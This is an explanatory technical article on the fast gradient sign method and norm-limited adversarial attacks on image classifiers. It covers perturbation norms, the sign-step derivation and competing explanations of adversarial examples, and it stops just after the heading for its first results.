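# The fast gradient sign method and L-infinity adversarial attacks: how the distortion metric shapes the perturbation

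## Adversarial examples and the norms that measure them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. In an example from MIT lecture notes, adding noise too faint to see makes a classifier label a photograph of a pig as an airliner. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced one of the simplest ways to make such an image, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value at once by the same small amount.

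Without a limit on the change, the task would be trivial, because an attacker could replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner. Researchers therefore measure the change with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. FGSM and its successors limit the largest change to any pixel value. Other attacks limit the overall length of the change or the number of pixels changed. These limits allow very different alterations to the same picture.

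### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier takes a colour image as a list of numbers, called coordinates, with three for each pixel (red, green and blue). An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for photographs, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 coordinates. A neural network uses this list, written $x$, to compute a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people treat as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

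The loss $L(x, y)$ is a number that grows as the network's output for image $x$ gets further from the label $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y$. A probability of 0.9 for the right class gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's internal parameters (weights) to make the loss small on a large set of labelled images.

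An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L(x, y)$, has one entry per coordinate, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate rises. If an entry is 0.5, raising its coordinate by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, yields all 150,528 entries in one backward pass, so anyone who has the weights can obtain them with little computation.

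### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true label and succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because the attacker picks a wrong label $t$ in advance and lowers the loss for $t$. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, so an untargeted attack may only make the model confuse two similar breeds. The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on the target, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

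Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one in which the attacker has minimal or no knowledge and can often only submit inputs and see the outputs. It calls anything in between a gray-box attack. FGSM in its plain form is a white-box attack because it needs the input gradient.

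Real attackers rarely have a model's weights, but *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that the white-box setting, which assumes they do, is the most common in research because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds an argument from cryptography that designers should assume the workings of a defence will leak. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands black-box attacks, but withstanding black-box attacks does not guarantee that it will withstand white-box ones.

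An attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes make up a threat model, the conditions under which a defender claims to be safe. Those conditions include the norm used to measure the changes. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that is claimed to be robust to perturbations of L2 norm up to 1.5, but that someone then fools with perturbations of L-infinity norm below 0.1. They call this useful research but not a break of the defence. Such perturbations can exceed the claimed L2 limit, since changing every coordinate of a 28 × 28 greyscale digit by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of 2.8.

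### Four ways to measure a perturbation

The perturbation, $\delta$, is the changed image minus the original, one number per coordinate. Four measures of it are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{the number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|,$$

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The L0 norm is the number of changed coordinates, regardless of how much each one changed. (It is called a norm by convention, but strictly it isn't one, since doubling a perturbation does not double its L0 value.) The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, and because it squares each change before adding, large changes contribute disproportionately. The L-infinity norm, or max norm, is the largest absolute change. For the perturbation $\delta = (3, -4, 0)$, the four values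 are 2, 7, 5 and 4, respectively.

Papers differ on what L0 counts. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values has changed, so the largest possible L0 distance for a 224 × 224 image is 50,176, rather than the 150,528 they would get by counting each colour value separately.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker changes every coordinate of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255, a limit many papers use. The table compares this perturbation with two that change far fewer coordinates.

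| Perturbation | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every coordinate moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | about 12.2 | about 4,722 | 150,528 |
| One coordinate moves across its full range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 148 coordinates move across their full range | 1 | about 12.2 | 148 | 148 |

The L2 figure in the top row is 8/255 times the square root of 150,528 (about 388), or about 12.2. The single flipped coordinate is about 32 times larger than the faint change to the whole image in L-infinity, but about 12 times smaller in L2 and thousands of times smaller in L1. Which change is smaller therefore depends on the norm.

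The bottom row has almost exactly the same L2 norm as the top one, although it alters only about a tenth of one percent of the coordinates. Both perturbations satisfy an L2 limit of 12.2, but only the one that changes every coordinate satisfies an L-infinity limit of 8/255. In *AttackBench*, a comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) describe the sequence L0, L1, L2, L-infinity as running from sparse perturbations, which change few coordinates, to increasingly dense ones, which change most of them a little. This order reflects what the attacks typically produce, not what the L-infinity limit requires. An attacker who uses the full limit changes every coordinate by 8/255, but changing only one coordinate by that amount also satisfies the limit.

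None of the four formulas takes into account what a picture shows or how people see, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which comes closest to human judgement. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits of this kind make a "highly limited" model of real threats, but defend it because a system that fails against small norm-limited changes will almost certainly fail against freer attackers. Withstanding those small changes, however, does not show that a system will withstand freer attackers, and real attackers often ignore such limits. NIST describes an analysis of 100 adversarial examples found among 4,600 inputs that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation.

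### The smallest change, or the most damage within a budget

Researchers were fooling linear spam filters with altered messages by 2004, as NIST recounts. The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who looked for the nearest image to $x$ that a network would assign to a chosen class $t$:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = t \ \text{ and } \ x + \delta \in [0,1]^n,$$

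where $f$ is the predicted label and $n$ the number of coordinates. The last condition keeps every value within the range of a real image. An exact solution is out of reach for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum instead, $c\,\|\delta\| + L(x+\delta, t)$, under the same range condition. The first term keeps the change small and the second pulls the image towards class $t$.

Their optimiser was L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that uses successive gradients to estimate how a function curves. They also had to search over the weight $c$, because too much weight on size leaves the label unchanged and too little gives a needlessly large perturbation. For a single image, each value of $c$ requires a new optimisation with many gradient computations. Goodfellow and colleagues judged that this took too much computation for training a network on a steady supply of such examples. DeepFool,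 a later method that also seeks small perturbations, ran more than 30 times faster, according to Wiyatno and colleagues.

The method was slow, but it worked on every network that Szegedy and colleagues tried. They altered photographs so that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled them "ostrich". On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced the accuracy of a small network with a test error of 1.64% to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused that network no errors, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

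Those distortion figures are root-mean-square changes per coordinate, so multiplying them by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates, gives the L2 norm. For a digit image with 784 coordinates, a distortion of 0.058 corresponds to an L2 norm of about 1.6. The average distortion for 64 AlexNet examples was 0.0065, which over 150,528 coordinates would be an L2 norm of about 2.5. Changing every coordinate by 8/255 would give an L2 norm about five times as large.

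The other way to pose the problem fixes the size in advance. The attacker receives a budget, $\varepsilon$, and does as much damage as it allows:

$$\text{maximise } L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

Cinà and colleagues name the two families minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks. FGSM is a fixed-budget attack, and so is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and returns to the permitted set after each one. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) groups them the same way but calls them "maximum-confidence" attacks. An attacker who maximises the loss has no reason to stop when the label changes and will usually use the whole budget. The model therefore often gives a wrong answer with high confidence, but the attack does not measure how small the perturbation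 could have been.

Researchers usually report the success rate of a fixed-budget attack at one budget, say 8/255, and the mean or median size of the successful perturbations for a minimum-norm attack. Both figures summarize a curve of success rate against budget. Let $d_x$ be the size of the smallest successful perturbation that an attack finds for image $x$. The share of images with $d_x \le \varepsilon$ is the success rate at budget $\varepsilon$, and the median of $d_x$ is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half of the images. A success rate at 8/255 gives only one point on the curve, so two attacks that both reach 100% there may need very different budgets to do so.

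Success rates also depend on which images are counted. Cinà and colleagues plot robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly, and their curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy when $\varepsilon$ is zero. An image that the model already gets wrong therefore counts as a success at distance zero. Other researchers attack only images that the model first classifies correctly. If a model is right 80% of the time, an untargeted attack that does nothing has a success rate of 20% under the first definition and 0% under the second.

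### Pixel scales

A budget can be interpreted only if the scale of the pixel values is known. Image files commonly store each coordinate as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255, and many researchers divide by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner report everything on that range, so turning one greyscale pixel from black to white counts as a change of 1 rather than 255. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) states both forms of the problem for pixel values between 0 and a general maximum, M. The mathematics is the same for any M, but the size of a budget can depend on it. A budget of 8/255 on the 0 to 1 scale is 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The L2 norm in the worked example grows by the same factor, from 12.2 to about 3,104, and only the L0 count stays the same.

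Some code uses other ranges. The sample attack in AI Village's *Gradient Attacks* works on images scaled from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide, so the equivalent of 8/255 is 16/255, or about 0.063. Many networks take normalised inputs, made by subtracting an average value from each coordinate and dividing by a standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, 8/255 becomes about 0.125. If the three colour channels have different deviations, the same pixel budget becomes a different number for each channel. *Introduction to adversarial robustness*, a set of tutorial notes, avoids this by adding the perturbation to the original image before normalising.

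The $\varepsilon$ values in the paper that introduced FGSM are easy to misread because they refer to different pixel scales. Goodfellow and colleagues use 0.007 for photographs, 0.25 for handwritten digits and 0.1 for the small colour images of CIFAR-10. They explain that 0.007 is the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network converts the pixel values. On the 0 to 1 scale that step is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the converted range must be nearly two units wide. The 0.25 is on the 0 to 1 scale and is about eight times the usual 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it on the grounds that the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them. The 0.1 applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it equals a fifth of a standard deviation. How many of the original 255 steps that represents depends on the preprocessing code.

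## Theory: why a limit on the largest change moves every pixel

FGSM approximately solves the fixed-budget problem by treating the loss as linear in the image near $x$. Under an L-infinity limit, the best perturbation of a linear function moves every coordinate up or down by the full budget, except coordinates that have no effect on the loss. An L2 or L1 limit gives a very different perturbation from the same gradient.

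### From the loss to the sign of its gradient

Write $g$ for the gradient $\nabla_x L(x, y)$. For a small perturbation, the first-order Taylor approximation of the loss is

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + g \cdot \delta, \qquad g \cdot \delta = \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

The attacker cannot change the first term, so they maximize $g \cdot \delta$ while keeping $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every coordinate $i$.

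This limit applies to each coordinate separately. Moving one coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ does not reduce what the attacker may do to the others, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. The term $g_i \delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and is as big as the limit allows, which makes the term equal to $\varepsilon |g_i|$. Doing this for every coordinate gives

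$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(g), \qquad g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon \|g\|_1,$$

where the sign function returns +1, −1 or, for an entry of exactly zero, 0. The adversarial image is $x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$. A targeted attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the target label $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

A coordinate with a tiny gradient entry therefore moves as far as the one with the largest entry. Moving it adds little to the loss, but it doesn't increase the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, which is already $\varepsilon$.

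The perturbed image must also be valid, so an attacker clips its pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. On a digit with a black background, clipping cancels the change at every black pixel that the formula would make darker. The clipped perturbation is still optimal for the linear problem because the range condition, like the limit on the largest change, applies to each coordinate separately.

### The same gradient under other norms

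Under an L2 limit, the squares of all the changes must add up to at most $\varepsilon^2$, so changing a coordinate that has little effect leaves less room to change those that have more. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g \cdot \delta$ is at most $\|g\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$, and the two are equal only when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $g$. The best perturbation is therefore $\varepsilon g / \|g\|_2$, which moves each coordinate in proportion to its gradient entry and gives a gain of $\varepsilon \|g\|_2$.

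Under an L1 limit, one unit of change to coordinate $i$ raises the loss by $|g_i|$, so the attacker gains most by putting the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest $|g_i|$. The gain is $\varepsilon \|g\|_\infty$. In a real image, that coordinate can't move past 0 or 1, so any remaining budget goes to the coordinates with the next largest $|g_i|$.

The result also has a geometric explanation. With two coordinates, the L-infinity limit restricts perturbations to a square with sides parallel to the axes, the L2 limit to a disc, and the L1 limit to a diamond with its corners on the axes. A linear function reaches its maximum over a square or a diamond at a corner. At a corner of the square, both coordinates have moved by the full $\varepsilon$, while at a corner of the diamond only one has moved.

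Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, solved the linear problem for the whole family of p-norms, $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. The L1 and L2 norms are the cases $p = 1$ and $p = 2$, and the L-infinity norm is the limit as $p$ grows. Their solution is

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(g_i) \left( \frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q} \right)^{1/(p-1)}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

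The exponent $1/(p-1)$ controls how evenly the change spreads across coordinates. At $p = 2$ the exponent is 1, and the changes are proportional to the gradient. As $p$ grows, the exponent falls towards 0. Any positive number to the power 0 is 1, so the changes become equal in size and the formula becomes FGSM. As $p$ falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the whole change goes to the steepest coordinate. (Lyu and colleagues' formula for $p = 1$ leaves out the sign and the absolute value, so it works only if the steepest entry is positive.) If one gradient entry is eight times another, its coordinate moves 64 times as far at $p = 1.5$, 8 times as far at $p = 2$, about 2.8 times as far at $p = 3$ and equally far under the L-infinity norm.

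In every case, an attack can raise a linear loss by at most $\varepsilon \|g\|_q$, where the q-norm is the dual of the p-norm that limits the perturbation. The dual norm of $g$ is the largest value that $g \cdot \delta$ can take when $\|\delta\|_p$ is at most 1. L-infinity and L1 are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual.

The dual norm also determines the penalty that training against an attack adds to the loss. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) showed in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that if half of the training loss comes from FGSM examples, this penalty is, to first order, $\varepsilon/2$ times the L1 norm of the gradient. For training on L2 examples, the L2 norm replaces the L1 norm.

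### A gradient with four coordinates

In an image with only four coordinates, the gradient might be $g = (4, -2, 1, -0.5)$, which has an L1 norm of 7.5, an L2 norm of about 4.61 and an L-infinity norm of 4. An attacker could change every coordinate by the same amount, with the signs of $g$, change each coordinate in proportion to $g$, or change only the first coordinate. The table gives the rise in the linear loss when each of these perturbations is scaled to fill the budget at the top of the column.

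| Shape of the perturbation | L-infinity norm 0.1 | L2 norm 0.2 | L1 norm 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient | **0.75** | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gradient | 0.53 | **0.92** | 1.13 |
| First coordinate only | 0.40 | 0.80 | **1.60** |

The sign shape has the same value in all three columns because the same perturbation, $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1, -0.1)$, exactly fills all three budgets. The other two shapes grow from left to right. Scaled to an L-infinity norm of 0.1, the gradient shape is $(0.1, -0.05, 0.025, -0.0125)$, and most of its coordinates are well inside the limit. Its L2 norm is only 0.115, so under an L2 budget of 0.2 it can be scaled up by a factor of about 1.7.

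Each shape does more damage than the others under the norm for which it is the optimal solution. The sign shape does almost twice as much damage as the single coordinate under the L-infinity limit and less than half as much under the L1 limit. Calling one of these attacks stronger than another therefore makes sense only if we say which quantity is held equal.

The three budgets follow a rule that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues propose for comparing norms, $\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_\infty n^{1/p}$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates. It gives each norm a budget just large enough to change every coordinate by $\varepsilon_\infty$. The rule is reasonable but favours sparse attacks, which can concentrate the whole budget on a few coordinates. For a 224 × 224 colour image and $\varepsilon_\infty = 8/255$, the L1 budget is large enough to change thousands of coordinates by their full range.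 The linear approximation would be unreliable for changes that large.

### How far the sign step departs from the gradient

Under the L2 limit in the example, the sign step gains 0.75 where the gradient step gains 0.92, a ratio of 0.81. That ratio is the cosine of the angle between the two steps:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g \cdot \text{sign}(g)}{\|g\|_2 \, \|\text{sign}(g)\|_2} = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2}.$$

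Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) derive the same expression in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* and note that it lies between $1/\sqrt{n}$ and 1 if no entry of $g$ is zero. It equals 1 only if all the entries have the same magnitude, and it approaches $1/\sqrt{n}$, about 0.0026 for a 224 × 224 colour image, when one entry is much larger in magnitude than the rest.

If the gradient's entries were independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector would be close to $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ for a large image, or about 0.80, which is an angle of 37 degrees. FGSM would then achieve about 80% of the best possible gain for its L2 norm. A gradient step under an L-infinity limit falls further short of the best possible gain. The largest of 150,528 normal draws is typically about 4.5 standard deviations from zero, and the whole step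 has to be scaled down until that entry is within the limit. Its gain would be little more than a quarter of FGSM's.

The entries of a real gradient may not be normally distributed. If 1% of them had magnitude 30 and the rest had magnitude 1, the cosine between the gradient and its sign vector would be 0.41. More than half of the sign step's L2 length would then go to coordinates that each barely affect the loss.

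Cheng and colleagues consider this angle a defect of sign-based attacks, even under an L-infinity limit. In their two-dimensional illustration, the gradient has components 0.5 and 0.1, and taking signs turns the step by 33.7 degrees. They propose replacing each sign step with a gradient step of the same L2 length and clipping whatever exceeds the L-infinity limit. Their argument is consistent with the derivation because it concerns attacks that take many small steps, where an early step can move some coordinates further than the sign step would and still stay within the overall limit. For a single step that uses the whole limit, no allowed perturbation raises a linear loss more than $\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$ does.

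### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues arrived at the method by considering a linear model, whose score $w \cdot x$ is a weighted sum of the input's $n$ coordinates. The perturbation $\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$ raises the score by $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$, which equals $\varepsilon m n$ if the weights have average magnitude $m$. (The paper writes the perturbation as $\text{sign}(w)$, without the $\varepsilon$, but includes $\varepsilon$ in the total.) The effect on the score therefore grows with $n$, while the perturbation's L-infinity norm stays at $\varepsilon$.

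With 150,528 coordinates, an average weight of 0.001 and a budget of 8/255, the score rises by about 4.7, and each coordinate contributes only a tiny part of that increase. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, the same increase takes a score of −2 to 2.7 and raises the probability from 12% to 94%.

The changes add up only because their signs match those of the weights. Random signs with the same $\varepsilon$ raise some terms and lower others, so the average effect is zero and its typical size is $\varepsilon \|w\|_2$. For normally distributed weights and 150,528 coordinates, the effect of matching signs, $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$, is about 310 times larger. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues found: a network that failed on small adversarial changes made no errors on larger random noise.

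Logistic regression on two classes is a case where FGSM needs no approximation. The model gives the class $y = 1$ a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)})$ and the class $y = -1$ the remainder, so its loss is

$$L(x, y) = \log\left(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b)}\right).$$

The image affects the loss only through the margin $y(w \cdot x + b)$, and the loss always rises as the margin falls, so the perturbation that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most. That perturbation is the FGSM step, $-y\,\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, which lowers the margin by exactly $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$ for any $\varepsilon$.

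Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.6% of the images before an FGSM step with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and 99% after it. About 97% of the images must therefore have been classified correctly by a margin of no more than $0.25\,\|w\|_1$. With more than two classes, the method is approximate even for a linear model, because each class has its own weights and one perturbation usually can't match the signs of all of them.

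Two later papers dispute the growth with $n$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that designers usually give a network smaller starting weights when it has more inputs, to keep its internal values at a steady size. Typical weights then shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so $\varepsilon m n$ grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. Going from a 784-coordinate digit to a 150,528-coordinate photograph multiplies the number of coordinates by 192 but the effect by only about 14. They prove this rate for most common network types before training. In their experiments the dependence on $n$ persisted after training, although strong regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple or smooth) weakened it. Under their rule for scaling budgets, the effect grows at the same rate for every p-norm.

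Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the argument altogether. They note that if more pixels increase the effect of the perturbation, they also increase $w \cdot x$, the score the attacker has to overcome. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of coordinates by 51, and trained a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest gap, at each size. Both models had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling the models on 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large size. Dividing these norms by $\sqrt{n}$ gives a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

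The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how the weights relate to the images. Before training, the weights have random signs, so the terms of $w \cdot x$ largely cancel, and as the number of pixels increases, the score grows more slowly than the effect of an attack. A linear model trained on enlarged digits has smooth weights that match the digits' shapes, so the terms add up and the score grows as fast as the attack's effect. When an image has many pixels, small changes to each can therefore outweigh the evidence in the image, but whether they do depends on what the model has learned.

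### Does linearity cause adversarial examples?

The derivation holds for any loss that has a gradient. It gives the best small step but doesn't explain why a step as small as 8/255 so often changes the label. For the label to change, $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$ has to be large compared with the margin by which the model classifies the image correctly. Researchers disagree about why it so often is, but FGSM doesn't depend on the explanation.

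Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that deep networks are so nonlinear that tiny pockets of wrong answers are scattered near every image, as rational numbers are among the reals. But designers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly, because these are easier to train. A rectified linear unit, for example, passes on positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If networks are close to linear, a perturbation designed for a linear function should also fool them, and FGSM did fool a wide variety of models. Radial basis function (RBF) networks, which respond strongly only to images close to certain stored points, were more resistant. They still misclassified many perturbed images, but with almost no confidence.

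The success of FGSM alone does not show that linearity is the cause, so "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also examines what happens along the direction of the FGSM step. The experiment varied $\varepsilon$ over a wide range for an image of a 4 and recorded the scores that a maxout network gave to the ten digits. (Each unit of a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions.) The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of $\varepsilon$. If wrong answers came in tiny pockets, the label would have changed back and forth. However, the experiment used only one image and one network, and a maxout network is made of linear pieces by construction, so only the length of the pieces is informative.

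Their other evidence was that different models often choose the same wrong label. They made adversarial examples for a maxout network and showed them to a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. On examples that both the maxout network and the other model got wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. They concluded that networks trained in the usual way all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, but acknowledged that this does not explain every shared mistake.

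If models chose among the nine wrong digits at random, they would agree about 11% of the time, so the linear classifier's 84.6% agreement is good evidence that the models share something. The RBF network is much less linear, but it also agrees far more often than chance. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes this to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour. The agreement could equally come from the images, if they contain patterns that any good classifier learns to use.

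### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin argue that linearity is not enough to cause adversarial examples, and they built a linear classification problem as a counterexample. They used images of 100 × 100 pixels whose left half was random noise and whose right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and to weight the right half evenly. Moving an image to the boundary between the classes turned its right half mid-grey, and moving it further produced an image that a person would also assign to the other class. The model therefore had no adversarial examples, even though it was linear and had 10,000 inputs.

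They also doubt that we can learn much about deep networks from the linear model of 3s and 7s. Its perturbations are visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas the perturbations that fool networks on photographs are faint and look like fine noise.

Their explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Suppose the corner pixels of every training image are almost constant. A linear classifier can then give those pixels large weights with almost no effect on how it classifies ordinary images, since the weights shift every image's score by nearly the same amount. But an attacker can change the corner pixels, and a small change there now has a large effect on the score. Geometrically, the decision boundary has tilted along a direction in which the data barely vary, which brings it close to the images without changing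 how it classifies them.

In one of the paper's calculations, the data vary a million times less in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary along the low-variance direction from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the classification of only 0.2% of the images. If that direction is perpendicular to the line between the class averages, the paper's formulas imply that the tilt cuts the distance from each average to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

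In their experiments, overfitting produced such tilts. When they replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise, an SVM with suitable regularisation hardly tilted. An SVM forced to classify every training image correctly, including the noise, tilted by 97% of a right angle, and faint, noise-like perturbations could fool it. On the 3s and 7s, the tilt rose from about 5% to 92% of a right angle as they relaxed the regularisation, and the test error was lowest at an intermediate setting.

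They only hypothesised that this extends to deep networks, and admitted that nobody knew how to regularise such networks effectively. In a follow-up, *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) conjecture that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

### Patterns that people do not use

In the tilting account, a boundary can also tilt because a direction along which the data vary little still helps to tell the classes apart, and the tilt then improves accuracy. Tanay and Griffin allow for this in linear models but suspect overfitting in deep ones. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that deep networks are fragile because they rely on faint patterns that do predict the label.

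"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if the average of $y f(x)$ is positive, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation for each image. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a model for using both kinds, because it measures accuracy only on unperturbed images.

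Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They took each training image, picked a wrong class at random and perturbed the image, within an L2 norm of 0.5, until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the image with the wrong class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as ships and cats as trucks. A new network trained only on this set still classified 63.3% of the unperturbed test images correctly. Random guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gives 95.3%.

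To rule out help from the visible content, a stricter version of the experiment gave every class a fixed wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, were labeled as horses. A network that learned from what people see would classify every real dog as a horse and score close to zero on the normal test set. The trained network scored 43.7%.

They also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images to keep only the features used by an adversarially trained model. A network trained normally on these images correctly classified 85.4% of the unmodified test images, and 48.2% under L2 attacks of size 0.25. The same training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%. Since only the training images differed, much of the fragility must have come from the data.

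These results are strong evidence against overfitting as the main cause. If the perturbations exploited quirks of one network's decision boundary, a second network could not have learned from them to recognise unaltered photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the success of FGSM supports the linearity explanation, but they note that some adversarial examples lie where the loss isn't close to linear and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

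They do not claim to have found the only cause. They cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights.

Other papers question what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small details that people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, so robust and non-robust features would not be separate. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a harder test than classification, arguing that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose image representations from them alone.

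Whether a feature is robust depends on the norm that limits the attacker's perturbation. For a linear feature $f(x) = u \cdot x$, the largest possible shift is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of $u$, which is $\varepsilon \|u\|_1$ for an L-infinity attacker, $\varepsilon \|u\|_2$ for an L2 attacker and $\varepsilon \|u\|_\infty$ for an L1 attacker. For example, suppose one feature spreads its weight evenly over all 150,528 coordinates, another depends on a single coordinate, and both weight vectors have an L2 norm of 1. A change of 8/255 per coordinate can shift the first by 12.2 but the second by only 0.031. An L2 attacker can shift both equally, while an L1 attacker can shift the second 388 times as far as the first.

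## Experiments with one-step and many-step L-infinity attacks

If the loss is linear, no perturbation within an L-infinity budget raises it more than the sign step. A neural network's loss is only roughly linear, and only close to the image, so researchers had to test how well one step works and how much an attacker gains by taking many. They found that a network can learn to resist a single step and still fail against several, which made some early defences look much better than they were.

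### FGSM as an algorithm

To attack an image $x$ with label $y$ and budget $\varepsilon$, the attacker does the following:

1. Run the network on $x$ and compute the loss $L(x, y)$.
2. Run backpropagation once to get the input gradient $g = \nabla_x L(x, y)$.
3. Compute $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$.
4. Clip every coordinate of $x'$ to the range from 0 to 1.

The targeted form uses the loss for a chosen label $t$ and subtracts the step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tried setting $t$ to a random class and to the class with the lowest predicted probability. An attacker who does not know the true label can use the network's prediction instead.

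The attack takes one forward and one backward pass. Checking whether the label has changed takes another forward pass.

### The first results

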